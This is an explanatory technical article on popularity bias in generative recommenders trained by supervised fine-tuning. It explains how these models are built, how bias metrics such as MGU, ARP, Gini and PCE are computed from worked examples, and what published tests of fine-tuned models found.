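# Popularity bias in generative recommenders trained by supervised fine-tuning

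## How generative recommenders are built and fine-tuned

A recommender system selects, from a catalogue too large to browse, the few items a person is likely to want, such as videos, news articles or shoes. A generative recommender is a language model that takes a record of a person's past behaviour and generates a recommendation token by token, much as a chatbot generates an answer. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a special symbol. Developers usually start with a pretrained language model and adapt it by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on examples with a known right answer. In most examples, the right answer is the item that a past user chose next.

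Models trained this way often have popularity bias, meaning they recommend popular items more, and niche items less, than users' past choices warrant. Older recommenders have this bias too, but in a generative model it can come from parts that older systems lack, such as the codes that represent items or the search that turns token probabilities into a list of recommendations.

### Scoring a catalogue, or writing an answer

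A conventional recommender computes a score for each candidate item, sorts the items by score and shows the user the top *K*. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) writes the score of item *i* for user *u* as *f(u, i)*. Large services use a faster method. One network turns the user into a vector (a list of numbers), another turns each item into a vector, and the inner product of the two is the score. The item vectors are stored in an index, where a nearest-neighbour search quickly finds high-scoring items.

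Rajput, Mehta and colleagues (2023), in *Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval*, did away with the index. Their model, TIGER, writes out the identifier of the next item directly. An item's probability is then a product over its tokens:

$$P(\text{item}\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{1:t-1})$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y₁* to *y_T* are the tokens that spell the item, and π_θ is the probability that the model, with parameters θ, gives each token given the ones before it. Two items that begin with the same tokens share factors in this product, so training that makes one more likely can also make the other more likely. Ishihara (2026), in *Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity*, emphasizes the effect on exposure, which is how often each item appears in the lists shown to users. A ranker scores existing articles, whereas a generator uses token probabilities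 learned from repeated strings and may simply produce the strings that appeared most often in its training data.

### Titles, item codes and free text

The simplest output is the item's title. Ishihara's model generates headlines from Nikkei Online, a Japanese news service, and *Process-Supervised LLM Recommenders via Flow-guided Tuning* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses the titles of films and other products. Using titles helps because a pretrained model has already learned something about the words in them. But titles are long, and on a large service the text is messy.

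Many large services instead use semantic IDs, which are short sequences of code tokens that each stand for an item. Older systems number their items arbitrarily, so the number carries no information about the item (*IDs That Mean Something*, a 2026 tutorial by Li, Salah and colleagues, gives the examples of book #892 and movie #4200). A semantic ID comes from the item's content, and similar items share their first tokens.

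Other systems write free text that names no item. *A Cascaded Generative Approach for e-Commerce Recommendations* (Hasani, Shahidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the grocery service Instacart in which one model writes a theme for each row of the shop's front page ("Flavor builders for weeknight meals") and another writes keywords that a retrieval system uses to fetch products. *AIGQ* (Xu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that writes search queries for users to tap on the homepage of the Chinese shopping site Taobao. In these systems, popularity bias can appear before any products are shown, when the models write the same few themes or queries for everyone. Hasani and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can make their keyword model "over-index on frequent themes and keywords" and neglect niche interests. They list this as a limitation and give no figures for it.

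### How a semantic ID is made

The starting point is an embedding, a vector of perhaps several hundred numbers that an encoder computes from the item's title, description or images. Similar items get nearby vectors. Quantization replaces such a vector with the number of the closest entry in a fixed table of vectors, called a codebook. A single codebook of manageable size is too coarse to tell millions of items apart, so the method repeats the step on whatever is left over. D'Amico, De Nadai and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Semantic ID-based Generative Retrieval for Large-Scale Podcast Discovery at Spotify*, write it like this, with *x* for the embedding and μ_{m,j} for vector number *j* in codebook *m*:

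$$r_0=x,\qquad c_m=\arg\min_j\lVert r_{m-1}-\mu_{m,j}\rVert,\qquad r_m=r_{m-1}-\mu_{m,c_m}$$

The quantizer finds the codebook vector closest to its input, records that vector's number, subtracts the vector from the input, and repeats these steps on the remainder with the next codebook. The recorded numbers are the semantic ID.

For example, an invented film might have an embedding of only two numbers, (0.9, 0.4). The closest vector in the first codebook is vector 2, (1, 0), and subtracting it leaves (−0.1, 0.4). The closest in the second codebook is vector 3, (0, 0.5), and subtracting that leaves (−0.1, −0.1). This is exactly vector 1 in the third codebook, so the film's ID is (2, 3, 1). A similar film at (0.95, 0.6) matches the same vectors in the first two codebooks, but the remainder is (−0.05, 0.1). That is closer to vector 2 in the third codebook, (0.1, 0.1), so its ID is (2, 3, 2).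 The early tokens give the rough category, and later tokens add detail. Rajput and colleagues found this pattern in Amazon's beauty products, where the first token corresponded to a broad category.

Spotify uses four codebooks of 256 vectors each, which adds only 1,024 tokens to the model's vocabulary and allows 4.3 billion combinations. *Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* (Kangaspunta, Hajji et al., 2026) reports that the e-commerce company uses three codebooks of 8,192 vectors each. Even with so many possible codes, different items often share one, and Shopify has only about 30 distinct codes for every 100 products. Rajput and colleagues append an extra token to distinguish items that share a code. Shopify's search instead picks the product with the highest quality score among them, and that score is partly based on popularity. Popularity can therefore affect the results after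 the language model has generated a code, and changing the model's training can't remove that effect.

### From a user's history to a training example

Suppose someone watched *The Terminator*, *Gremlins* and *Big*, and then *Back to the Future*. For fine-tuning, the prompt contains an instruction ("recommend the next film") and the first three titles, and the target is the fourth. Systems with semantic IDs use codes instead of titles. Real prompts usually contain more information. Spotify's includes the user's country and favourite topics, a vector that summarises long-term taste, and an instruction to recommend either familiar or unfamiliar shows.

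The training objective is the cross-entropy loss, here as Gao and colleagues give it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{1:t-1})$$

The loss is the average, over the tokens in the target, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, given the prompt and the correct tokens before it. For the target "Back to the Future", if the model gives "Back" a probability of 0.10, then "to" 0.90, "the" 0.60 and "Future" 0.95, the loss is about 0.74, and most of that comes from the first word. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

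Each training step adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. The token probabilities at each position add up to 1, so when "Back" gains probability, the first tokens of other titles together lose the same amount. The loss usually excludes the prompt's tokens. Kangaspunta and colleagues, for example, apply it only to the completion. Ishihara instead joins the headlines from whole browsing sessions into sequences and trains the model to continue them.

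Training targets don't always simply record what users chose. YouTube's recommender PLUM trains on clicked videos, but the clicks are sampled according to a handcrafted reward, so some are more likely than others to become training examples (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025). One of Taobao's two models learns from a list that starts with the query the user clicked, followed by the queries that the site's existing ranking model ranks highest. Instacart's keyword model learns from keywords generated by a larger language model. If the Taobao or Instacart model favours common queries or keywords, the cause may be the system that supplied the labels, and the click logs alone won't be enough to identify it.

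The codes do not appear in a language model's pretraining data, so developers add a stage before fine-tuning in which the model learns to connect them with titles, descriptions and other text. At this stage, Shopify puts products with at least $1,000 in yearly sales in a separate data stream and trains on it for eight passes, compared with 1.33 for the whole catalogue. Strong sellers therefore get more training than other products even before fine-tuning begins.

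### From probabilities to a list

When serving a real user, the model receives a prompt but no target. Without constraints, it can generate a title that no film has or a code that belongs to no item. At YouTube, He and colleagues put the rate of invalid codes below 5% after fine-tuning. Constrained decoding prevents invalid outputs by arranging all valid ones in a prefix tree, where items with the same opening share a branch, and setting the log-probability of any token that leads off the tree to minus infinity at each step. In *Vectorizing the Trie*, Su, Katsman and colleagues (2026) also use the tree to limit recommendations to part of the catalogue. In one YouTube deployment, the model could generate only the codes of 20 million fresh videos.

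Beam search then produces several candidates. At each step it keeps the *M* partial outputs with the highest cumulative probability and drops the others. Suppose a catalogue has four films: *Back to the Future*, *Back to School*, *Blade Runner* and *Alien*. For the user above, the model gives "Back" a probability of 0.40, "Blade" 0.35 and "Alien" 0.25. With *M* = 2, the search drops "Alien" at the first step. "Blade" leads only to *Blade Runner*, which keeps the probability of 0.35. "Back to" leads to *Back to the Future* at 0.22 and *Back to School* at 0.18, and the search keeps the more probable one. The final list is *Blade Runner*, then *Back to the Future*, even though *Alien* was more probable than *Back to the Future*. The search dropped *Alien* because "Back" had the combined probability of two titles at the first step.

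A wider beam makes such losses rarer but takes more computation. *Towards Reliable, Scalable, and Value-Aligned Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) describes a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, that keeps 512 partial codes. The system then looks up the items that the surviving codes represent, and the best *K* form the top-K list. Taobao avoids the beam by training its model to write an ordered list of queries as a single output.

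### Where these systems run

By 2025 generative recommenders had reached some of the largest services. PLUM supplies long and short videos on YouTube. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a generative system in Kuaishou's two main feeds, which have 400 million daily users. In 2026 Spotify reported that its model raised the discovery of new shows by up to 14.3% in tests with millions of listeners. *LLM-Based Generative Retrieval for Snapchat Content Recommendation* (2026) describes a test of a generative model in Snapchat's content feed. Shopify has added its model to its search and recommendation systems, and Taobao's query writer is also live. In Instacart's online test, additions to the cart rose by 2.7% per page view, but the test used the large teacher model, GPT-5, rather than the fine-tuned student.

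In most of these services, the generated list goes into a pool of candidates, often alongside the output of older systems, and a separate ranking model decides what to show the user. At Kwai Brazil, a short-video service, generated candidates account for 57% of everything shown, according to *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026). The ranking model can reduce a bias in the generator or make it worse, so counting items in the generated list can give a different result from counting the items users see.

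### The long tail, and what counts as bias

A few items receive most of the interactions (clicks, purchases, plays), and a long tail of others receives a handful each. The table gives an invented example, with 1,000 interactions across a catalogue of 10 items and 1,000 recommendations that a model made to the same users.

| Item | Interactions | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 560 |
| B | 250 | 340 |
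| C | 120 | 60 |
| D | 80 | 25 |
| E | 50 | 10 |
| F | 35 | 5 |
| G | 25 | 0 |
| H | 20 | 0 |
| I | 12 | 0 |
| J | 8 | 0 |

*Echoes in Filter Bubble* (Yin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) follows a common convention of calling the most popular 20% of items the head and the remaining 80% the tail. In this catalogue the head is items A and B, which drew 65% of the interactions.

It is reasonable to recommend A, since four in ten choices went to it and a system that hid it would serve those users badly. But the model recommended A and B too often. It gave them 90% of its recommendations, 25 percentage points more than their share of the data, and never recommended G, H, I or J, which people had chosen 65 times. If it had given the head 65%, it would have had no popularity bias by this standard at the level of head and tail, even though two of the ten items would still have received nearly two thirds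 of the exposure.

Popularity bias is always an excess over some reference, and people choose different references. Gao and colleagues compare recommendations with the histories in the training data. Someone who thinks every item deserves equal exposure would expect A and B to get 20%, and would find even the proportionate model 45 points over. An engineer replacing an old system may care most about whether the new one recommends a narrower range of items. At YouTube, He and colleagues counted how many different videos it took to cover 95% of what PLUM and the older model each showed. PLUM needed 2.6 times as many as the older model for long videos and 13 times as many for short ones. This is good evidence that a generative recommender can spread exposure more widely than the system before it. The comparison doesn't show whether PLUM still favours popular videos beyond their share of what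 people watch, because the older model may have favoured them far more.

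## How to measure whether a model over-recommends popular items

Measuring popularity bias means comparing what a model recommends with what it would recommend if it had no bias. The procedure has four steps:

1. Count each item's interactions in the training data, sort the items by that count, and divide them into groups such as head and tail. Keep the same groups for every model in the comparison.
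2. Choose the reference, meaning the distribution of recommendations that would count as unbiased.
3. Generate a list of *K* recommendations for every test user, with the same *K* and decoding settings for each model. If the model writes titles, match each title to an item in the catalogue and record how many match nothing.
4. Compare the lists with the reference.

Popularity bias is measured against a reference, which is often the data. *Item-side Fairness of Large Language Model-based Recommendation System* (Jiang, Bao and colleagues, 2024) argues that each item group's share of recommendations should match its share of users' past interactions. *User-centered Evaluation of Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2021) argues for judging a system against each user's own interest in popular items, since some people like them far more than others do. *From Insight to Intervention* (2026)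 treats equal exposure for every item as the ideal. Readers need to know which reference a bias figure uses to interpret it.

### Two models with the same hit rate

Suppose two models each recommend two items to each of ten test users from the previous section's invented catalogue. The items' training counts were A 400, B 250, C 120, D 80, E 50, F 35, G 25, H 20, I 12 and J 8, and A and B are the head.

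| User | Item chosen next | Narrow model | Wide model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A, B | A, B |
| 2 | A | A, B | A, B |
| 3 | A | A, B | A, C |
| 4 | A | A, B | B, F |
| 5 | B | B, A | B, A |
| 6 | B | B, A | A, E |
| 7 | C | A, B | C, A |
| 8 | D | A, B | D, A |
| 9 | E | A, C | A, B |
| 10 | F | A, C | B, G |

The hit rate, HR@K, is the share of test users whose chosen item is in their top *K*. Both models have six hits in ten, so HR@2 is 0.60 for each.

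Splitting the hit rate by the popularity of the chosen item distinguishes the two models. Six users chose a head item and four chose a tail item. The narrow model found all six head choices (a head hit rate of 1.00) and none of the tail choices, while the wide model found four head choices and two tail choices. A paper that splits the hit rate this way should state its denominator, because two tail hits are 0.50 of the four tail cases but 0.20 of all ten cases. *A Survey on Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2023) describes a single metric, popularity-stratified recall, that gives more credit for finding long-tail items. Two separate rates are less convenient than one number, but they make it easier to see what a correction gained and lost.

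### Group shares: MGU and DGU

Jiang and colleagues start from the gap for a single group *G*, which they call group unfairness:

$$\text{GU}(G)=\text{GP}(G)-\text{GH}(G)$$

GP is the group's share of all recommended slots, and GH is its share of the interactions in users' histories. A positive gap means that the model over-recommends the group. Two metrics then combine the gaps:

$$\text{MGU}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{G\in\mathcal{G}}\lvert\text{GU}(G)\rvert,\qquad \text{DGU}=\max_{G}\text{GU}(G)-\min_{G}\text{GU}(G)$$

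Mean group unfairness (MGU) is the average absolute gap across groups. Disparity group unfairness (DGU) is the difference between the signed gaps of the most over-recommended and most under-recommended groups.

The narrow model gives the head 18 of its 20 slots, a share of 0.90 compared with 0.65 in the data. The head's gap is +0.25 and the tail's is −0.25, so MGU is 0.25 and DGU is 0.50. With two groups, the gaps are always equal and opposite, so DGU is always twice MGU. DGU adds information only when there are more groups, such as the five that Jiang and colleagues use or the eight that Gao and colleagues use.

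Yin and colleagues print a formula for two groups without the absolute value signs, which would give zero for every model. Their reported values are well above zero, so they presumably used the signs in their calculation.

### Average popularity and spread

Average recommendation popularity (ARP) skips the groups. It takes the mean training count of the items in each user's list and averages that over users:

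$$\text{ARP}=\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}\frac{1}{|L_u|}\sum_{i\in L_u}\varphi(i)$$

Here *U* is the set of test users, *L_u* is the list for user *u*, and φ(*i*) is the number of times item *i* occurs in the training data. The narrow model's ARP is (10 × 400 + 8 × 250 + 2 × 120) / 20 = 312. A model that recommended items exactly in proportion to their training shares would have an ARP of 248.

ARP needs a benchmark like that because it has no natural zero and grows with the size of the log. One baseline that Yin and colleagues tested has an ARP@10 of 339 on musical instruments and 119 on art supplies, but that doesn't mean it is three times as biased on instruments. The definition of ARP also varies between papers. The formula in *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues, 2026) averages over the set of recommended items, so an item shown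 to everyone counts once. Taken literally, it gives the narrow model 257 and the wide model 137.

Catalogue coverage is the share of items that appear in at least one list. It is 3 of 10 for the narrow model and 7 of 10 for the wide one. A single appearance is weak evidence of exposure, and *From Insight to Intervention* counts an item only if it appears at least five times. In a test this small, that rule would give both models a coverage of 2 of 10, so the threshold has to suit the number of lists.

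The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, measures how unevenly the model spreads exposure. With the *n* items of the catalogue sorted from least to most recommended, and *e_i* for the exposure of the *i*-th:

$$\text{Gini}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(2i-n-1)\,e_i}{n\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_i}$$

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all items get equal exposure and close to 1 when one item in a large catalogue gets all of it. The narrow model's exposures are seven zeros, then 2, 8 and 10, which gives (5 × 2 + 7 × 8 + 9 × 10) / (10 × 20) = 0.78. The coefficient is 0.62 for the wide model and 0.59 for the training data.

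The coefficient must include the zeros for items the model never recommended. Computed only over recommended items, it drops to 0.27 for the narrow model and 0.46 for the wide one, which reverses their ranking. *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) explicitly computes it over the full catalogue, including items with no exposure.

Their main measure is the number of distinct items that the model ranks first for at least one user. It is 2 for the narrow model and 4 for the wide one. This number can't exceed the number of test users, so models need to be compared on the same users.

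### When metrics disagree

Suppose an engineer notices the narrow model's MGU and tries to correct it by replacing B with C in the lists of users 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8. A still appears in all ten lists, B now appears in three, and C in seven. The head now fills 13 of the 20 slots, which exactly matches its 65% share.

| Metric | Narrow | Wide | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| HR@2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
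| HR@2, head cases | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| HR@2, tail cases | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| MGU | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| DGU | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| ARP | 312 | 256.5 | 279.5 |
| Coverage | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Gini | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Distinct items ranked first | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The patched model has a perfect MGU score, better than the wide model's. It does worse than the wide model on every other exposure measure except DGU, and it still never recommends a tail item to a user who wanted it. MGU depends only on how much exposure each group gets, so giving all of the tail group's exposure to one item scores the same as spreading it across all eight.

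MGU and ARP can also move in opposite directions in real experiments. When Yin and colleagues removed one component of their system, MGU@10 on musical instruments improved from 0.096 to 0.011, but ARP@10 worsened from 210 to 236.

Measures of spread can also conflict. In one test on sports products, Li and colleagues trained a model further with rewards for naming the item the user chose. The number of distinct items ranked first fell from 840 to 788, but coverage of the top ten rose from 0.269 to 0.304 and the Gini coefficient improved slightly. On a screen that shows only one recommendation, the number of distinct items ranked first matters more.

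A reasonable minimum is therefore a group-share metric, a measure of spread over individual items, and the hit rate for tail cases.

### Comparing each user with their own history

All the exposure metrics so far pool the users. A system could send blockbusters to people with niche tastes and obscure films to people who like blockbusters, and the totals would look fine. Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel (2024), in *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems*, propose a metric for each user, the log popularity difference:

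$$\Delta(u)=\frac{1}{|L_u|}\sum_{i\in L_u}\log\varphi(i)-\frac{1}{|H_u|}\sum_{i\in H_u}\log\varphi(i)$$

*H_u* is the set of items in the user's history. The metric is the average log popularity of the recommendations minus that of the history. Suppose user 8 had previously chosen C, E and F. With natural logarithms, the narrow model's list (A, B) gives a difference of 1.67 and the wide model's list (D, A) gives 1.10. Exponentiating these differences gives the ratio of the recommendations' geometric mean popularity to the history's, which is 5.3 for the narrow model and 3.0 for the wide model. Both lists are too mainstream for this user, although the wide model looked nearly unbiased in aggregate.

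Lichtenberg and colleagues derived the metric from five requirements:

- It should become more stable with more data.
- It should be zero when the recommendations and the history are equally popular on average.
- Swapping the recommendations and the history should only change the sign.
- A given increase in popularity should matter more for an obscure item than for a famous one.
- Making a recommended item more popular should always raise the score.

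Popularity lift, an older metric, is the relative difference between the two raw averages. It fails several of these requirements. If the history averages 0.5 and the recommendations average 1, the lift is +100%, but if the two are swapped, it is −50%. The Gini coefficient, applied to the popularity of the items in a list, fails the last requirement. If all the items are equally popular and their popularity rises by the same amount, the coefficient doesn't change.

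The first requirement is the main reason for the logarithm. Item counts often follow a power law, in which a few items have enormous counts. For the film ratings in MovieLens 10M, Lichtenberg and colleagues fitted a curve so heavy-tailed that its theoretical mean is infinite. Any real dataset has a finite average, but one or two blockbusters in a short history can dominate it, and taking logs reduces their influence.

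In the same MovieLens tests, picking films at random scored −4.02 rather than zero, because the films in people's histories are much more popular than those in the catalogue as a whole. Always recommending the most popular films scored +1.46.

Schirmer and colleagues object that the metric compares only averages. If a user likes both A and J, the most and least popular items, a list of D and F, two middling items, gives a difference of only −0.07, although neither is similar in popularity to anything in the user's history. They also argue that the metric depends on the scale of the data. This objection is weaker, because if every item's count doubles, both averages rise by log 2 and the difference stays the same, so only uneven growth changes it.

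Their alternative, popularity calibration error (PCE), compares whole distributions. For each of several levels τ, such as 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1, the evaluator finds the popularity that a share τ of the recommended items do not exceed. The evaluator then computes the share of the user's history that does not exceed it either, written τ̂:

$$\text{PCE}(u)=\frac{\sum_{\tau\in T}(\hat\tau-\tau)^2}{|T|}$$

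Here *T* is the set of levels. In the example, all the recommended items have a count of 80 or less, but only half the items in the history do, so PCE detects the mismatch. Squaring removes the direction of the mismatch, so a PCE value alone can't show whether a list is too popular or too obscure. Schirmer and colleagues recommend plotting τ̂ against τ to recover the direction.

### Text outputs: varied words and varied items

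For models that write titles, Gao and colleagues add two measures of diversity. Word entropy pools all the words in the recommended titles and computes

$$H=-\sum_{w}p(w)\log p(w)$$

where *p(w)* is the share of the pool taken up by word *w*. It is higher when the model uses many different words about equally often. The type-token ratio is the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words.

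Both measures count words rather than items. A model that recommends *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* to four people uses six words equally often, which gives an entropy of 2.58 bits. A model that recommends *Rocky*, *Rocky II*, *Rocky III* and *Rocky IV*, one to each person, has an entropy of only 1.66 bits, though it recommends four times as many films. The type-token ratio ranks the two models correctly (0.25 for the first and 0.57 for the second), but it depends on sample size. If four more people receive the same *Rocky* films, the ratio halves, so it is comparable only between samples of about the same size.

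The confusion occurs in published results too. On Amazon's CDs dataset, Gao and colleagues tested D³, a method that changes how a fine-tuned model decodes and adds scores from a conventional recommender. It raised word entropy from 5.90 to 7.64, meaning the wording of the titles became more varied. But it also raised DGU from 0.217 to 0.355, the worst score of all the methods they compared, meaning the exposure of popular and unpopular CDs moved further from the data.

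Counting distinct titles is a better measure, but it counts a garbled headline as a new title. Ishihara therefore uses several measures on the generated news headlines, including a semantic score that runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the headlines are more alike in meaning. The model generated 20,689 distinct headlines, against 101,026 in the reference data, and the semantic score rose from 0.19 to 0.34. A Gini-based measure of concentration rose only from 0.900 to 0.907, so relying on it alone would have hidden most of the narrowing.

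Matching the text to catalogue items avoids these problems, but evaluators must then decide how to treat outputs that match nothing. When Lichtenberg and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to avoid blockbusters, the number of unmatched titles rose from 0.6 to 3.4 in every ten. Some may have been real niche films missing from MovieLens. Dropping them without reporting it would make the model look more mainstream than it is.

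### Other measurement mistakes

Overall accuracy alone can hide a large change in which items a model recommends. In an experiment on beauty products by Li and colleagues, further training lowered HR@10 only from 0.0851 to 0.0843, while the number of distinct items ranked first fell from 1,317 to 837. Across their four settings, the hit rate for users who had chosen items of medium popularity fell by 9% to 56%.

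Another mistake is to compare figures that use different head cut-offs. The patched model above has an MGU of zero when the head is the top 20% of items. If the head is the top 30%, which adds C, it gets every recommendation slot but makes up only 77% of the data, so MGU rises to 0.23. MGU also depends on the number of groups. The absolute gaps can add up to at most 2, so the maximum MGU is 1 with two groups, 0.4 with five and 0.25 with eight. Yin and colleagues report an MGU@10 of 0.338 for one baseline on musical instruments with two groups, and 0.108 with five. If those figures appeared in separate papers, a reader might mistakenly conclude that one model had two thirds less bias than the other.

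Changing the list length can reverse which of two models scores better. On MovieLens, Jiang and colleagues compared BIGRec, a fine-tuned language model, with SASRec, a conventional recommender. BIGRec's MGU was much worse for the first recommendation (0.104 against 0.024) but better for the top ten (0.018 against 0.029). This is probably because BIGRec generates one title and then fills the list with the catalogue items whose embeddings are closest to it, so the lower places reflect the matching step more than the model itself. *UFO* (2025) measures only the first item for this reason. That is sensible for diagnosing the model, but an evaluation of the service should cover the whole list, because users see all of it.

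Finally, many test datasets no longer contain the rarest items. Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026), in *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, surveyed 517 papers and found that researchers mostly prepare data with filters that require a minimum number of interactions. Gao and colleagues, for example, remove users and items with fewer than five interactions, and their preparation cut the CD catalogue from 179,277 items to 5,841. The top 20% of the original catalogue would be about 35,900 items, six times as many as the whole filtered catalogue, so many of the CDs that count as tail items after filtering were probably head items before it. A good tail score on filtered data is therefore weak evidence about the items most affected by popularity bias.

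Researchers who must filter out users and items with few interactions should at least do it reproducibly. *Where Do We Go From Here?* (2022) found that the order of filtering users and items changed the size of one Amazon dataset by about 22,000 users. It recommends repeating both filters until every remaining user and item meets the minimum, which gives the same dataset whichever filter comes first.

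## What tests of fine-tuned models show

Most researchers who have tested fine-tuned recommenders on film, game and shopping data found that popular items made up a far larger share of the recommendations than of the data. The gap varies widely, and a few well-known results seem to show the opposite.

### Head and tail items in three recommenders

Yin and colleagues tested three recommenders that generate semantic IDs (LETTER, LC-Rec and ED²) on Amazon data for musical instruments, art supplies and video games. LC-Rec's results were the most lopsided, with 24,212 head items (the most popular 20% of the catalogue) and only 560 tail items among its recommendations. These must be counts of places in users' lists rather than distinct items, because the total is the same for Ghost, their proposed corrected model.

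Head items filled 97.7% of the places in LC-Rec's recommendations on musical instruments, and tail items filled 2.3%. Its MGU@10 there was 0.338, which with two groups is the head's share of recommendations minus its share of the reference data. If the counts behind the 97.7% come from the same data, the head made up about 64% of the reference and the tail about 36%.

| Data | Model | HR@10, all | HR@10, tail | MGU@10 |
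|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments | LETTER | 0.066 | 0.004 | 0.144 |
| Instruments | LC-Rec | 0.105 | 0.004 | 0.338 |
| Instruments | ED² | 0.107 | 0.010 | 0.231 |
| Art supplies | LETTER | 0.052 | 0.009 | 0.128 |
| Art supplies | LC-Rec | 0.110 | 0.027 | 0.291 |
| Art supplies | ED² | 0.099 | 0.017 | 0.288 |
| Video games | LETTER | 0.038 | 0.010 | 0.140 |
| Video games | LC-Rec | 0.094 | 0.024 | 0.274 |
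| Video games | ED² | 0.085 | 0.015 | 0.293 |

All three models have much lower hit rates for tail items than overall. LC-Rec's hit rate was up to 45 times higher for head items than for tail items.

LETTER recommended tail items more often than LC-Rec, and its MGU (lower is fairer) was about half of LC-Rec's or less on all three datasets. But the tail items it recommended were mostly not the ones users chose. On art supplies and video games, it found fewer than half as many of the tail items that users actually chose as LC-Rec did, so users with niche tastes were no better off.

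### Whether larger models are less biased

LC-Rec can use language models of different sizes. Yin and colleagues write that the bias "is not mitigated spontaneously" as the model grows from 0.6 billion parameters to 8 billion. Their own results are more encouraging than that:

| Parameters | HR@10, all | HR@10, tail | ARP@10 | MGU@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.098 | 0.0021 | 404 | 0.355 |
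| 1.7 billion | 0.103 | 0.0033 | 386 | 0.351 |
| 4 billion | 0.111 | 0.0074 | 301 | 0.330 |
| 8 billion | 0.117 | 0.0092 | 269 | 0.314 |

Larger models have less popularity bias in this test, and every measure improves with each increase in model size. From the smallest model to the largest, ARP falls by a third and the tail hit rate more than quadruples, while the overall hit rate rises by only 19%.

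The larger models still had a lot of popularity bias. MGU fell by only about a tenth. If head items again make up 64% of the data, tail items' share of recommendations rose from about 1% to about 5%, still well below their 36% share of the data. This small shift probably explains little of the fall in ARP. More likely, the 8-billion-parameter model still recommended head items nearly all the time but chose less popular ones. An engineer who switches to a larger model can expect better accuracy and somewhat more variety among popular items, but will still need to correct the bias against tail items separately.

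### Finer groups and higher temperatures

In *Beyond Uniform Token Training*, Chiu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained TIGER on Amazon musical instruments data and divided the items into ten groups by frequency. Ten groups can show how the excess varies within the head and the tail, which a two-way split can't. They compared how often TIGER predicted items from each group with how often users chose items from that group next. TIGER recommended popular items too often and rare items too seldom.

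These tests compare recommendations with users' real next choices, which rules out a shift in users' tastes as the explanation for the apparent bias. If tastes had moved towards popular items after the period covered by the training data, even an accurate model would look biased in a comparison with old histories. In a comparison with users' next choices, the shift would appear in both the recommendations and the choices.

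Gao and colleagues found the same pattern in a model that generates titles. They fine-tuned a language model with BIGRec's method on Amazon's CDs and Video datasets and used constrained decoding. They then sorted the items into five groups by how often they appeared in the training histories. The most popular group made up a larger share of the top-five lists than of the histories.

Gao and colleagues also tested temperatures of 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0. Raising the temperature flattens the model's token probabilities before the decoder uses them. The decoder raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 2, for example, it takes square roots, so two tokens with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 end up at 0.67 and 0.33. Higher temperatures reduced the excess, but it persisted at every setting.

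Changing the sampling temperature doesn't change the order of the tokens by probability. If the first word of a blockbuster's title is the most probable token, it stays the most probable at any temperature. Raising the temperature also makes unlikely tokens more probable, whether they lead to a niche film that suits the user or to one that doesn't.

### Generating an item or searching for it

These tests do not show whether generation itself adds to the bias, because none includes a conventional recommender trained on the same data. In *Revisiting Generative vs. Dense Retrieval*, Tu, Liu and Sun (2026) come closer to isolating this effect. They trained one language model for both generation and dense retrieval, the vector search that many conventional recommenders use. The model could either generate semantic IDs with beam search or supply the vectors for a search, so the two versions differed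 mainly in this last step.

They used two datasets of Amazon toys, from 2014 and 2023, and scored each toy's value to the shop:

$$v_i=0.25\,\text{pop}_i+0.25\,\text{rate}_i+0.50\,\text{brand}_i$$

The three components are the toy's popularity, its star rating and its brand's footprint, each expressed as a percentile rank from 0 to 1. For each user, Tu and colleagues counted a toy in the top 50 as relevant if it was in the same narrow category as the toy the user chose next, and took the value of the best relevant toy. Among users for whom both methods found a relevant toy, generation scored higher on this measure by an average of 0.020 on the 2014 data and 0.016 on the 2023 data.

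Because the score is a weighted sum, popularity's share of the lead can be calculated. Suppose the best toy from generation has ranks of 0.9 for popularity, 0.6 for rating and 0.7 for brand, for a score of 0.725. The best from dense retrieval has ranks of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, for a score of 0.525. The lead is 0.20. Popularity has a weight of 0.25, so it contributes 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10, or half of the lead.

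Among users for whom generation won, popularity contributed 49.8% of the lead on the 2014 data and 65.4% on the larger 2023 data. Popularity has only a quarter of the weight in the score, so its share of the lead was about twice its weight on the 2014 data and about 2.6 times its weight on the 2023 data.

Dense retrieval found the toy the user chose more often than generation did. In 2014, its top 50 included that toy for 22.8% of users, compared with 16.7% for generation. In 2023, the figures were 8.4% and 5.2%. The gap was widest for toys that never appeared in the training data. Dense retrieval found 47 of 296 such toys in 2014, while generation found none. In 2023, dense retrieval found 27 of 1,899 and generation found 5.

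Tu and colleagues then reranked dense retrieval's top 200 candidates by averaging each toy's similarity score with its value score. After reranking, dense retrieval scored higher than generation on value in both datasets and still found the chosen toy more often. The gain in value is partly built in, because the value score helps rank the toys and is also used to measure the result. Still, the experiment shows that giving popular, well-rated toys from big brands the same bonus for every user is enough to match generation's apparent advantage.

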